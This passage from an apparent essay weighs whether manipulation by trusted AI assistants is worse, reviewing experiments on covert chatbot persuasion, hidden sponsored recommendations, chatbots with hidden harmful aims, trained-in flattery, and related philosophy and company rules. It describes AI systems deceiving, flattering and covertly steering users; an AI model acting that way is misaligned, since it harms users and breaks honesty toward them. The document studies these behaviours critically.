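On the greater-harm view, it may not matter much why someone doesn't raise objections. Objections help protect her from a bad argument, so a manipulator benefits if she doesn't bother to raise them. An assistant could then have some of a trusted adviser's advantage even over users who don't trust it. But people tend to be more careful when a falsehood would harm them, so users who don't argue with a chatbot about exercise may still check what it says about their savings.

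Other research does point to something like trust. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes work by Tormala and Lu. They found that people are more open to messages they disagree with if they think an AI wrote them, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The belief that AI is less intent on persuading them is the risky one. If the company behind an assistant takes a commission, the user is in the same position as the adviser's client, who didn't know that anyone was paying the adviser.

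Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't always change how persuasive it is. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, such conversations can reduce belief whether or not people realise that they are talking to an AI. The arguments may explain most of the effect there.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most persuasion experiments consist of one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes over a long period. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it, during which their average trust in it rose slightly, from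 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- *Covert persuasion* (1,422 people). The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- *Control* (1,106 people). The chatbot had no such instruction.
- *Overt persuasion* (632 people). These participants also used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. Then, as part of the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their mind about basic income.

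The chatbot's hidden instruction was to bring up basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. The researchers chose basic income because it comes up naturally in everyday conversations about money and most Americans don't have firm opinions about it.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (about 0.05 points on a five-point scale), compared with 0.36 (about 0.49 points) for the single overt conversation. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion would change the result by 1 percentage point, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, and the overt conversation would change it by 21.

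The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave everyone in the study an economics news story and a list of suggested economic topics, but 40% of the covert group still never saw one.

The rarity of covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Even among people who received one, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the overt effect. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested that the chatbot would have more chances to make the argument received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A covert conversation typically contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an overt one.

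The comparison also favours the overt conversation, because participants answered the final questions straight after it, while someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income a month earlier. The researchers planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

The study provides only weak evidence that trust makes covert persuasion more effective. Covert persuasion moved people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. The greater-harm view predicts this pattern, but a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if trust made no difference. The researchers also didn't assign people to trust the chatbot, so those who did may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

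Participants also had some warning, since they knew they were in a study and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Yet they said they trusted it about as much as the control group did.

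Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work even less well on issues where people have firmer views. But they also point out that a determined company could write a more forceful instruction or train a model specifically to persuade. Four weeks is also a short acquaintance compared with the client's ten years.

These results don't show that covert influence is weak when people ask for advice about purchases, health or relationships. A chatbot with a hidden political aim has to wait for a chance to bring up politics, but a user who asks which insurance policy to buy has already raised the subject. One of the researchers' preliminary tests suggests how much this difference matters. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and instructed it to present social media favourably to some people and give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes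 by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the main covert effect, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

### Hidden advertising

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers did not tell most participants that they had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Because the designation was random, sponsored books were no better or worse on average, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

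Some participants used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they hadn't noticed any bias.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
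| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, so people weren't simply accepting whatever the assistant showed them. The big increase came when the chatbot argued for particular books. This suggests that the message mattered more than any trust people already had in chatbots, although nobody in the experiment had used this chatbot before.

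Hiding the persuasion weakened it, which fits the small effect of Velez and colleagues' restrained instruction. But the covert version still led nearly twice as many people to sponsored books as the search page did, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. It would probably have been bigger if people had been choosing these books mainly because they thought the chatbot was impartial. Perhaps they noticed the label and reasonably concluded that a sponsored novel can still be good. A label might have more effect when people are choosing a pension.

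It isn't clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 in the search group. Some people may have resented what the chatbot had done, but the drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so it probably wasn't only a reaction to discovering a secret.

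*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the company running the chatbot gently nudged them to. The paper also reports that users can protect themselves by adding a short request. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations to about one forty-seventh of their previous rate in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. However, a user who trusts her assistant may see no reason to take this precaution, just as the client saw no reason to ring the fund company.

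### Bad advice about money and feelings

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants discussed imaginary decisions with an AI system. Some decisions were about purchases and others were about emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

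One version of the assistant was designed to help, a second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had a similar aim and a set of established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the second version, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. The corresponding figures for purchases were higher, but they differ between the paper's results section (61.4% and 28.3%) and its abstract (62.3% and 35.8%).

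The psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched. In the financial scenarios, the version given them used urgency, the adviser's tactic, in only 3% of its replies. It relied much more on making people feel good and diverting their attention.

Most people didn't seem to realise what was happening. In both kinds of scenario, over 85% of those who used the version with only a hidden aim found it helpful. A few mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, mostly in the financial scenarios.

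This shows that people can follow harmful advice from a system they consider helpful, but not that they follow it because they trust the system. The helpful and manipulative versions gave different advice, so the experiment compared messages rather than levels of trust. Sabour and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI made somewhat more harmful financial choices, but the association was weak and could easily be due to chance. Participants also couldn't lose real money, so they may have been less careful than the client would be with her savings.

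### Changing how much people trust the assistant

To find out what trust adds, researchers have to vary it, which is difficult. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an attempt that changed a chatbot's warmth and how closely it tailored its replies to the user. Neither change had a significant effect on trust.

Another approach is to track how trust changes as people use a system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 cases each. For each case, the doctor made an initial diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence figure, made a final decision, learned the right answer and rated the AI's trustworthiness. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

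The simulated AI didn't argue for its suggestions, and its errors were partly random, so doctors who trusted it weren't just responding to more eloquent advice. This is fairly good evidence that trust and lowered vigilance go together. But the experiment didn't assign levels of trust, doctors who reported more trust may have been less sure of themselves, and the AI had no hidden aim. Distrust also had a drawback, because doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the *correct* diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% for the other doctors.

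Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closest to the ideal test. In one of their four experiments, about 200 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The last was a question the student had confidently answered correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Every student therefore faced the same kind of deception, but the adviser's record differed.

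| Share persuaded of the wrong answer | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

When students could see how the adviser had done, a good record made the final deception about three times as likely to work. This supports the factual premise of the greater-harm view. The effect is large, but smaller than the sixfold difference in the invented figures for the adviser and the man on the train. When students couldn't see the results, the record made no significant difference, and even a consistently wrong adviser persuaded almost half of them to abandon a correct answer they had felt sure of.

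People usually ask AI assistants about things they don't already know. Someone who asks about a diet or a career move may not find out for years, if ever, whether the advice was good, so she could keep trusting the assistant whether or not it deserves her trust.

The stranger in this experiment also differs from the man on the train, because the passenger knows nothing about the man's record, whereas the students with the bad adviser had watched it fail four times. Another of the experiments better shows what people do when they have no record to go on. When an AI adviser disagreed with participants in their first conversation, it won them over 83% of the time. After a perfect record, it did so 90% of the time, which wasn't significantly higher. The 83% figure is inflated because the AI was right more often in those early conversations. A fairer comparison gives a rise from 74% to 90%, which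 was just significant.

So a good record may add something, but people rely heavily on an AI adviser they have only just met. Jones and colleagues conclude that this reliance mostly starts high and falls when people see mistakes. Human advisers did less well, winning over 50% of the people who disagreed with them in their first conversations and 51% after a perfect record. If these results apply more widely, an unfamiliar AI assistant is already closer to the adviser than to the man on the train in how readily people believe it, and years of use may widen the difference less than one might expect.

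But the students' attitude was closer to reliance than to trust. A good record also helped when the AI gave an answer without reasons, raising its success rate from 6% to 25% among students who saw the results. They seem to have learned that its answers were usually right, much as Kant's neighbours learned that he took his walks on time. In the first experiment, participants whose adviser was always wrong noticed its many errors. But they thought it about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them as that it was mistaken, so they could not know whether to be disappointed or resentful.

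An experiment on flagging manipulation comes nearer to testing trust in an assistant's intentions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open the reply to see which phrase was the problem, how the tactic worked and what hidden aim it might serve.

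The flags reduced the average shift in people's beliefs towards the chatbot's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. People who saw the flags also rated the chatbot lower on good intentions, by 0.84 standard deviations, and on ability, by 0.52. They seem to have decided that it was fairly capable but not on their side, which is close to what the client would think of her adviser after hearing about the commission.

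The flags may have worked by reducing trust, but they also explained the tactics and pointed to the manipulative wording, which might help even someone who still trusted the chatbot. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The result therefore fits the greater-harm view but doesn't show how much of the protection came from distrust.

The flags were also unusually accurate. Smith and colleagues took them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, because another AI model's attempts to identify the tactics from the text hardly agreed with human judgments. An ordinary user's assistant won't normally reveal such a plan.

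A simpler experiment would separate trust in an assistant's motives from the strength of its message. All participants could read the same recommendation for an insurance policy, with half first learning that the assistant's maker earns a commission on it. If the other half bought the policy more often, their belief that the assistant was impartial would explain the difference.

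## Judging manipulative influence by AI assistants

In the insurance example, a household-finance assistant invents a midnight deadline because the company behind it earns a commission, and a woman pays £40 a year too much as a result. Anyone who thinks she was betrayed as well as deceived has to say who betrayed her. It could be the assistant, or the company acting through it. Perhaps nobody betrayed her, and she can object only to the deception and the overpayment.

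On O'Neil's account, one person betrays another's trust only if he already owed her what she trusted him to do and knew that she trusted him to do it.

### Could the assistant betray her?

Pritchard's *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026) applies Baier's distinction between betrayal and mere disappointment to AI. An AI assistant is an object, but it answers questions much as a knowledgeable person would, so people tend to trust it as they would a person, which Pritchard thinks is a mistake.

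Pritchard's argument uses a very weak condition, that an informant worthy of personal trust must at least present what they believe to be true. He borrows a case from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution well because it is her job, although she doesn't believe it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them. But a pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons would probably feel betrayed on finding out that she didn't believe them. In Pritchard's view, generative AI can't meet the condition because it has no beliefs. He sees it as more like a thermometer than a liar, because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it uses.

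The claim about imitation is the weakest part of the argument. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent, and the claim gets harder to defend as models solve problems that nobody had solved before. But the assistant could have beliefs and still owe the woman nothing. A dog may well believe there are sausages on the table, and may sense that its owner trusts it to leave them alone, but it doesn't violate an obligation by eating them.

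The assistant passes the test of knowledge more easily than the test of a prior obligation. An assistant that has kept the woman's accounts for years has plenty of information about how much she depends on it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that some philosophers think AI cannot be trusted, either because it has no emotions or because nobody can hold it responsible. Responsibility seems more important here. The woman can demand that a human adviser apologise and hand over the commission, whereas an assistant can produce an apology but has nothing of its own to hand over.

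Other philosophers adapt theories of trust to fit AI, or treat trust in AI as a separate kind of trust. Donati rejects both "genuine" trust in autonomous systems and the idea that people merely rely on them as they rely on inanimate objects. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, keeps the word "betrayal" but defines it without mentioning mental states or moral intent, and ranks deceptive behaviours by how deeply they damage people's means of correcting errors. This may help engineers, but a fuel gauge that concealed its own faults might also count as betraying a driver under this definition, even though it wouldn't have wronged him.

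People who use an assistant a lot don't necessarily trust it. Baltes and colleagues criticise researchers who measure trust by how often programmers accept AI-written code, and point out that many programmers use these tools despite doubting their accuracy. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) warns that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see AI as human, and notes the view that trusting an artefact is a category mistake. If that view is right, the woman made this mistake, but someone may still have betrayed her.

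### Could the company betray her?

The company easily passes the first test. It has a duty not to deceive its customers for money, and it may have made them promises. Schneier similarly argues in *AI and Trust* that laws should restrict the people and corporations that build and control AI, not the AI itself.

The test of knowledge is less straightforward, because nobody at the company has heard of this woman. But the company knows that many customers trust its assistant, and it may well advertise on that basis. O'Neil requires knowledge because you don't insult someone by failing to live up to an honour you didn't know they had given you. Knowing that customers in general trust the assistant seems to be enough to meet this requirement, just as a banker who steals from his depositors can't defend himself by saying that he never met them.

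A more awkward point is that the woman may have trusted the assistant without thinking about the company. Suppose four members of a newspaper's staff take turns writing an advice column as "Aunt Dora". A reader has followed Dora's advice for years when the staff start taking money from a clinic to recommend it. He didn't trust the staff, since he didn't know they existed, and there is no Dora. He could still reasonably say that the newspaper betrayed his trust, because Dora is just the newspaper's way of talking to him.

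The same seems true of a company that instructs its assistant to favour whichever insurer pays. The comparison is weaker when the company didn't choose what the assistant did. It may have tested the assistant carefully and still not have known that it had learned to invent deadlines. In that case, perhaps nobody betrayed the woman, although she may feel betrayed, as people can feel betrayed by airbags. More than one company may also be involved. If an app's developer wrote the instruction about commissions, the developer is more likely to be the betrayer, and the company that built the underlying model may not know about the instruction.

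A user can also be too cynical to trust anyone, in which case no one can betray her trust. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument by the philosopher Ryan that people can rely on AI but not trust it. In his example, an employer is prejudiced against women but behaves decently to those who work for him, only because he is afraid of getting into trouble with the law. Staff who know this can rely on him without trusting him, so he can't betray their trust. The example fits companies at least as well as software, since a user may think that a company behaves well only because regulators are watching.

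### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

All three views assume that somebody manipulated the woman. When a company orders the manipulation, the company is the manipulator and the assistant is its tool. When the behaviour emerges from training, anyone involved may not have intended it, and many philosophers think manipulation requires an intention. Marcia Baron, for example, holds that a manipulator intends to get another person to do something and cares too little about that person as an agent.

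In "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues look for a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on the manipulator's mental states. They start from Anne Barnhill's account, on which manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, in ways that typically aren't in her interest. If no intention is required, this account counts too much as manipulation. For example, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for one and anxiously steps round it. The mud has affected her beliefs and emotions for the worse without manipulating her.

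Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. Something a person or machine does is manipulation only if it happens *partly because* it tends to influence people in that way. An advertising algorithm meets this condition because it shows someone a particular advertisement partly on the grounds that the advertisement is likely to make people like him click. The mud doesn't meet it, since Jane's fear of cracks is no part of why the mud looks like one.

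They also consider treating "the machine manipulated me" as loose talk, like saying that a crime scene suggests a burglary. The approach they find most promising is to ask which concept of manipulation would be most useful. They think a concept that doesn't require intention would help regulators find sources of repeated bad influence without judging what anyone was thinking.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, keeps the requirement of an aim but makes it easy to meet. On his account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method reveals any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk rejects the common view that manipulation must be hidden, because it implies that a salesman's trick stops being manipulation if the customer sees through it. That view also tempts people to tell customers to be more alert when the salesman is the problem.

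Klenk's definition of manipulation covers more than trickery or pressure. He admits that it includes a good deal of ordinary selling, but he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. A café that plays slow music so customers will stay and order cake is presumably manipulating them by his definition, and few of them would have much to complain about.

### Four cases

These accounts help with cases in which it is unclear whether an assistant manipulated anyone, let alone whether somebody betrayed them.

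1. *A hidden commission.* The assistant recommends an insurance policy because the company earns a commission on it, and doesn't mention this.
2. *Learned flattery.* An assistant praises people's ideas too much because users gave flattering answers higher ratings during training.
3. *Ineffective political argument.* A company secretly has its assistant argue against basic income, much as Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued about it with participants who had consented to a study. Almost nobody changes their mind.
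4. *Secret help.* A man who often complains of tiredness chats with his assistant late into the night. Without telling him, the company has designed it to give shorter, duller replies after midnight. He gets bored, goes to bed and feels much better.

| Case | Greater-harm view | Separate-wrong view | Graver-wrong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commission | Trust matters only if the user checks less or pays more | Company also betrays the user, even if the policy is good | One deception, more serious because the user trusted the assistant |
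| Learned flattery | Depends on what flattered people go on to do | Betrayal doubtful until the company knows | More serious if it counts as manipulation at all |
| Ineffective political argument | Trust adds almost nothing, unless risk counts | Betrayal complete, although the argument failed | Still worse than from a stranger, perhaps by less |
| Secret help | Trust makes it no worse, and possibly better | Betrayal counts against it unless the man agreed or the benefit justifies it | Needs a better justification than a stranger would |

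**The hidden commission.** If the policy is as cheap and as good as any other, then on the greater-harm view the company did nothing worse than an unfamiliar website that hid the same commission. On the separate-wrong view, the company also wronged the user by taking money from the seller while its assistant was supposed to be working for her. How convincing this is depends on what the company owed her. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) describes a cooking assistant that mentions a particular brand of appliance without disclosing that the brand is a sponsor. A recipe app may not owe its users impartial advice about mixers, in which case it resembles Gibert's saleswoman. An assistant that manages someone's finances is more like the friend who has agreed to help with the shopping.

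**Learned flattery.** In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In May, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

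The flattery can meet Pepp and colleagues' condition even if nobody intended it, since the model flattered people partly because flattery tends to win their approval. But the condition applies to each effect separately. Suppose a man quits his job to pursue a bad business idea because the assistant called it brilliant. The assistant praised the idea because praise gets good ratings, not because praise makes people quit their jobs. So it may have manipulated him into liking the answer, while his resignation was a side effect, though on the greater-harm view the resignation could easily be the worst part.

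Whether OpenAI betrayed anyone depends on what it knew and what it owed. It knew that people relied on ChatGPT, but before the release it had only a hint that something was wrong. On Stout's account, someone who is careless lets people down but doesn't betray them. If the company had understood the problem and kept the update because users came back more often, the case for calling it betrayal would be much stronger.

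Flattery can also be a manipulative way to gain trust, which complicates the idea that manipulation exploits trust that already exists. *CogManip* (2026), which tests models for manipulative behaviour, includes excessive catering to users to gain their trust as one of the tactics it tests for. A user who trusts an assistant because it flattered her is like someone who trusts a con artist because he befriended her.

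The greater-harm view has the least to object to in the political argument. Its defender can say that the company took a risk with people's political judgment, but Velez and colleagues' results make that risk look smaller. On the separate-wrong view, the argument's failure to persuade makes no difference to the betrayal. A user who trusted the assistant to help with her taxes can complain that the company was using the conversation to campaign. That complaint seems reasonable even if her opinion didn't change.

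**Secret help.** On Klenk's definition, the company manipulates the tired man, because its dull replies don't reveal any reason to go to bed. Barnhill's definition may not cover this case, since the influence is in his interest. There would be nothing to object to if he had asked the company to do this, but he didn't. The greater-harm view gives him no complaint based on trust, even if he would be annoyed to find out. The other two views give him one, though the benefit of a good night's sleep might outweigh it. The graver-wrong view is less definite than the table suggests, because closeness sometimes gives people more licence to steer each other. A wife who lets the conversation flag so that her husband will go to bed hardly wrongs him. A company probably doesn't gain the same licence by selling him a subscription.

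### A small shift among many people

The political case looks harmless partly because it concerns one user at a time. A shift of one percentage point among 100 million users is

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 people.

Suppose all 100 million users vote in a referendum that would otherwise pass by 50.5 million votes to 49.5 million. If a million of them switch from yes to no, it fails by the same margin. Similarly, if a hidden commission leads one user in a hundred to overpay by £40 a year, users lose £40 million a year in total, although no single loss is large enough to count for much under a rule like the one in the EU AI Act.

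So a defender of the greater-harm view can't dismiss an effect just because it is tiny for each person. But they need an accurate estimate of it, and Velez and colleagues couldn't distinguish their one-point effect from zero. A large number of users multiplies that uncertainty along with the effect. If the true shift could be anywhere from minus one point to three, the company may have moved anywhere from a million people away from its side to three million toward it.

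Scale and trust are also separate factors. A misleading poster that 100 million people walk past could do as much damage as a trusted AI assistant. Trust makes the harm greater only to the extent that people would have been influenced less without it.

On the separate-wrong view, the count instead includes everyone whose trust the company betrayed, even if their vote didn't change. If the company used the assistant to campaign against all 100 million users' wishes, and half of them trusted it not to, it betrayed 50 million people, at least 49 million of whom didn't change their vote. Nobody needs to identify the million who did, which helps because hardly any of them could prove that the assistant was the reason.

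### What an auditor would need

An auditor who wants to know how much harm an assistant does has to measure its effects on people, and small effects require very large experiments. Suppose she compares a group who use the ordinary assistant with a group who use the suspect version, and asks everyone how they would vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift in an evenly divided vote, at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

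2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000 people

in each group. Asking about their opinions beforehand would reduce this, but Velez and colleagues had only 1,422 people in their covert group. A company with millions of users can run such an experiment quite easily. An outside auditor usually can't, unless the company cooperates. Measuring what *trust* contributes would take still more people.

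A single document might be enough to establish betrayal. The auditor would look for hidden instructions, contracts with advertisers, records of what the company knew, and advertisements that invited people to trust the assistant. Under the graver-wrong view, she would need to show both that manipulation occurred and that the company had the sort of relationship with its users that makes manipulation worse.

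Under both accounts of manipulation, the auditor can run a test without knowing what anyone was thinking. Klenk suggests asking whether an app's designers would have chosen a feature, such as a notification, even if it didn't reveal any reasons to users. If they would have, it is manipulative. The auditor can try something similar directly on an AI assistant. She sends it the same request for insurance 1,000 times, then moves the commission from policy A to policy B and sends the request 1,000 more times. If recommendations for A fall from 700 to 300 and those for B rise by the same number, the commission explains the change. No single reply would have shown this, and each might have been accurate. *Unknown Unknowns* describes models that steer how people interpret things without making any claim that could be checked, so reading transcripts for false statements would miss some of the problem.

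Auditors should examine more than the assistant itself, because an assistant that passes every test can start favouring a sponsor a month later. Baltes and colleagues cite an argument by Manzini and others that users need evidence at three levels before they trust an assistant: how the assistant is designed, how its developer behaves, and whether outside bodies oversee it.

### Whether disclosure is enough

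On the greater-harm view, disclosure is enough if it prevents the harm, which it may not. Labels and a warning made no significant difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Jones and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, subtitled "Increased compliance with distrusted advice". Sah and colleagues found that people who learned about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. People may worry less about offending software, but explanations can backfire in another way. Baltes and colleagues note that people sometimes trust a system simply because it appears to have explained itself.

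On the separate-wrong view, disclosure works by changing what the company owes the user. A trustee can keep a profit if the beneficiaries give their informed consent. Likewise, a user who understands that her assistant earns commissions, and agrees to it, has no complaint of disloyalty when it earns one. But she has to understand the arrangement, and she might not learn from a small grey "Sponsored" label that the assistant would have recommended something else without the commission.

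Klenk's account gives a further reason for doubt, because he thinks manipulation can be entirely open, as a guilt trip often is. An assistant that announced, "I earn a commission on this, and I'll be so sad if you don't buy it," would disclose everything but still manipulate the user by pressure.

### Whether a warning removes the wrong

Companies often warn users not to rely on their assistants. On the greater-harm view, a warning is a precaution, like a wet-floor sign, and its value depends on its results. If it makes users more careful, the company's conduct is less harmful. But a warning also does some harm, because people who distrust an assistant reject its good advice too.

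O'Neil thinks people can't decline to be trusted. Suppose a company tells users not to trust its assistant, then finds that they trust it anyway. On his view, if the company already owed them honesty, the warning doesn't release it from its obligation to live up to their trust. If the warning does stop users from trusting the assistant, the company can't betray their trust, but it can still deceive them, or be disloyal to them if it owes them loyalty.

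The content of the warning also matters. A message that the assistant can make mistakes is about its competence, not whose interests it serves. Similarly, a cloakroom sign saying that customers leave their coats at their own risk probably covers a lost coat, but it doesn't entitle the attendant to go through the pockets. A notice that the assistant works for the shop would be more relevant, because it would warn users not to expect impartial advice. Even this would be less convincing if the company had also designed the assistant to sound like a devoted friend. If Pritchard is right that trusting the assistant as a person is a mistake, the company would be profiting from a mistake it encouraged.

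### What the companies' own rules forbid

AI companies publish rules for their models, and these can forbid covert influence as such or only influence that does harm.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, mostly does the former. In it, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, with no condition about harm. Another rule, which no developer or user can override, forbids an assistant to pursue goals of its own, including "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In one example, a user short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant is supposed to point out that the free plan may be all he needs.

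Developers who build products on the models have more freedom. In another example, OpenAI lets a shop instruct its assistant not to mention other shops and to steer customers towards its own products. But the February 2025 version didn't let developers make the assistant pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. This resembles the difference between Gibert's saleswoman and the false friend. By this standard, an insurer's own assistant may recommend the insurer's policies, but an assistant that claims to compare the whole market may not secretly favour whoever pays. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, which could apply to the covert campaign whether or not it worked.

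OpenAI's position on secret help is less clear. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda, which seems to rule out boring the tired man so that he goes to bed. Yet the Model Spec approves of answering evasively when a user who might be a child asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and few people would call that a betrayal.

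Later statements bear more directly on the hidden commission. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it said that advertisements would be labelled and kept separate from the answers, and would not influence them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit instead of revenue, and promised never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, but the main changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern other subjects, such as how assistants should relate to teenagers.

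Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains rules of both kinds. Claude is supposed to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a warning sign. This general rule covers the secret help and the failed political argument as well as harmful manipulation. But the protection that businesses using Claude can't switch off is narrower, and forbids manipulating users *against their interests*, for example through false urgency such as the midnight deadline. Anthropic also said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising and that advertisers wouldn't influence its answers.

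Google DeepMind's best-known rule on manipulation is about harm. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. None of the four cases comes near that threshold, except perhaps the political one if it had worked. But the framework is for deciding which models are dangerous, not how an assistant should treat the person it is talking to, so Google does not necessarily permit everything below the threshold. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI separately forbids people to use its tools for fraud and other deception.

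Rules like these don't guarantee good behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. But publishing such rules may change what a company owes its users. If it tells the public that commissions will never affect its assistant's advice, and the woman relies on this when she buys her insurance, the company has made her something very like a promise. She can then say what it owed her without a general theory of what AI companies owe their users.
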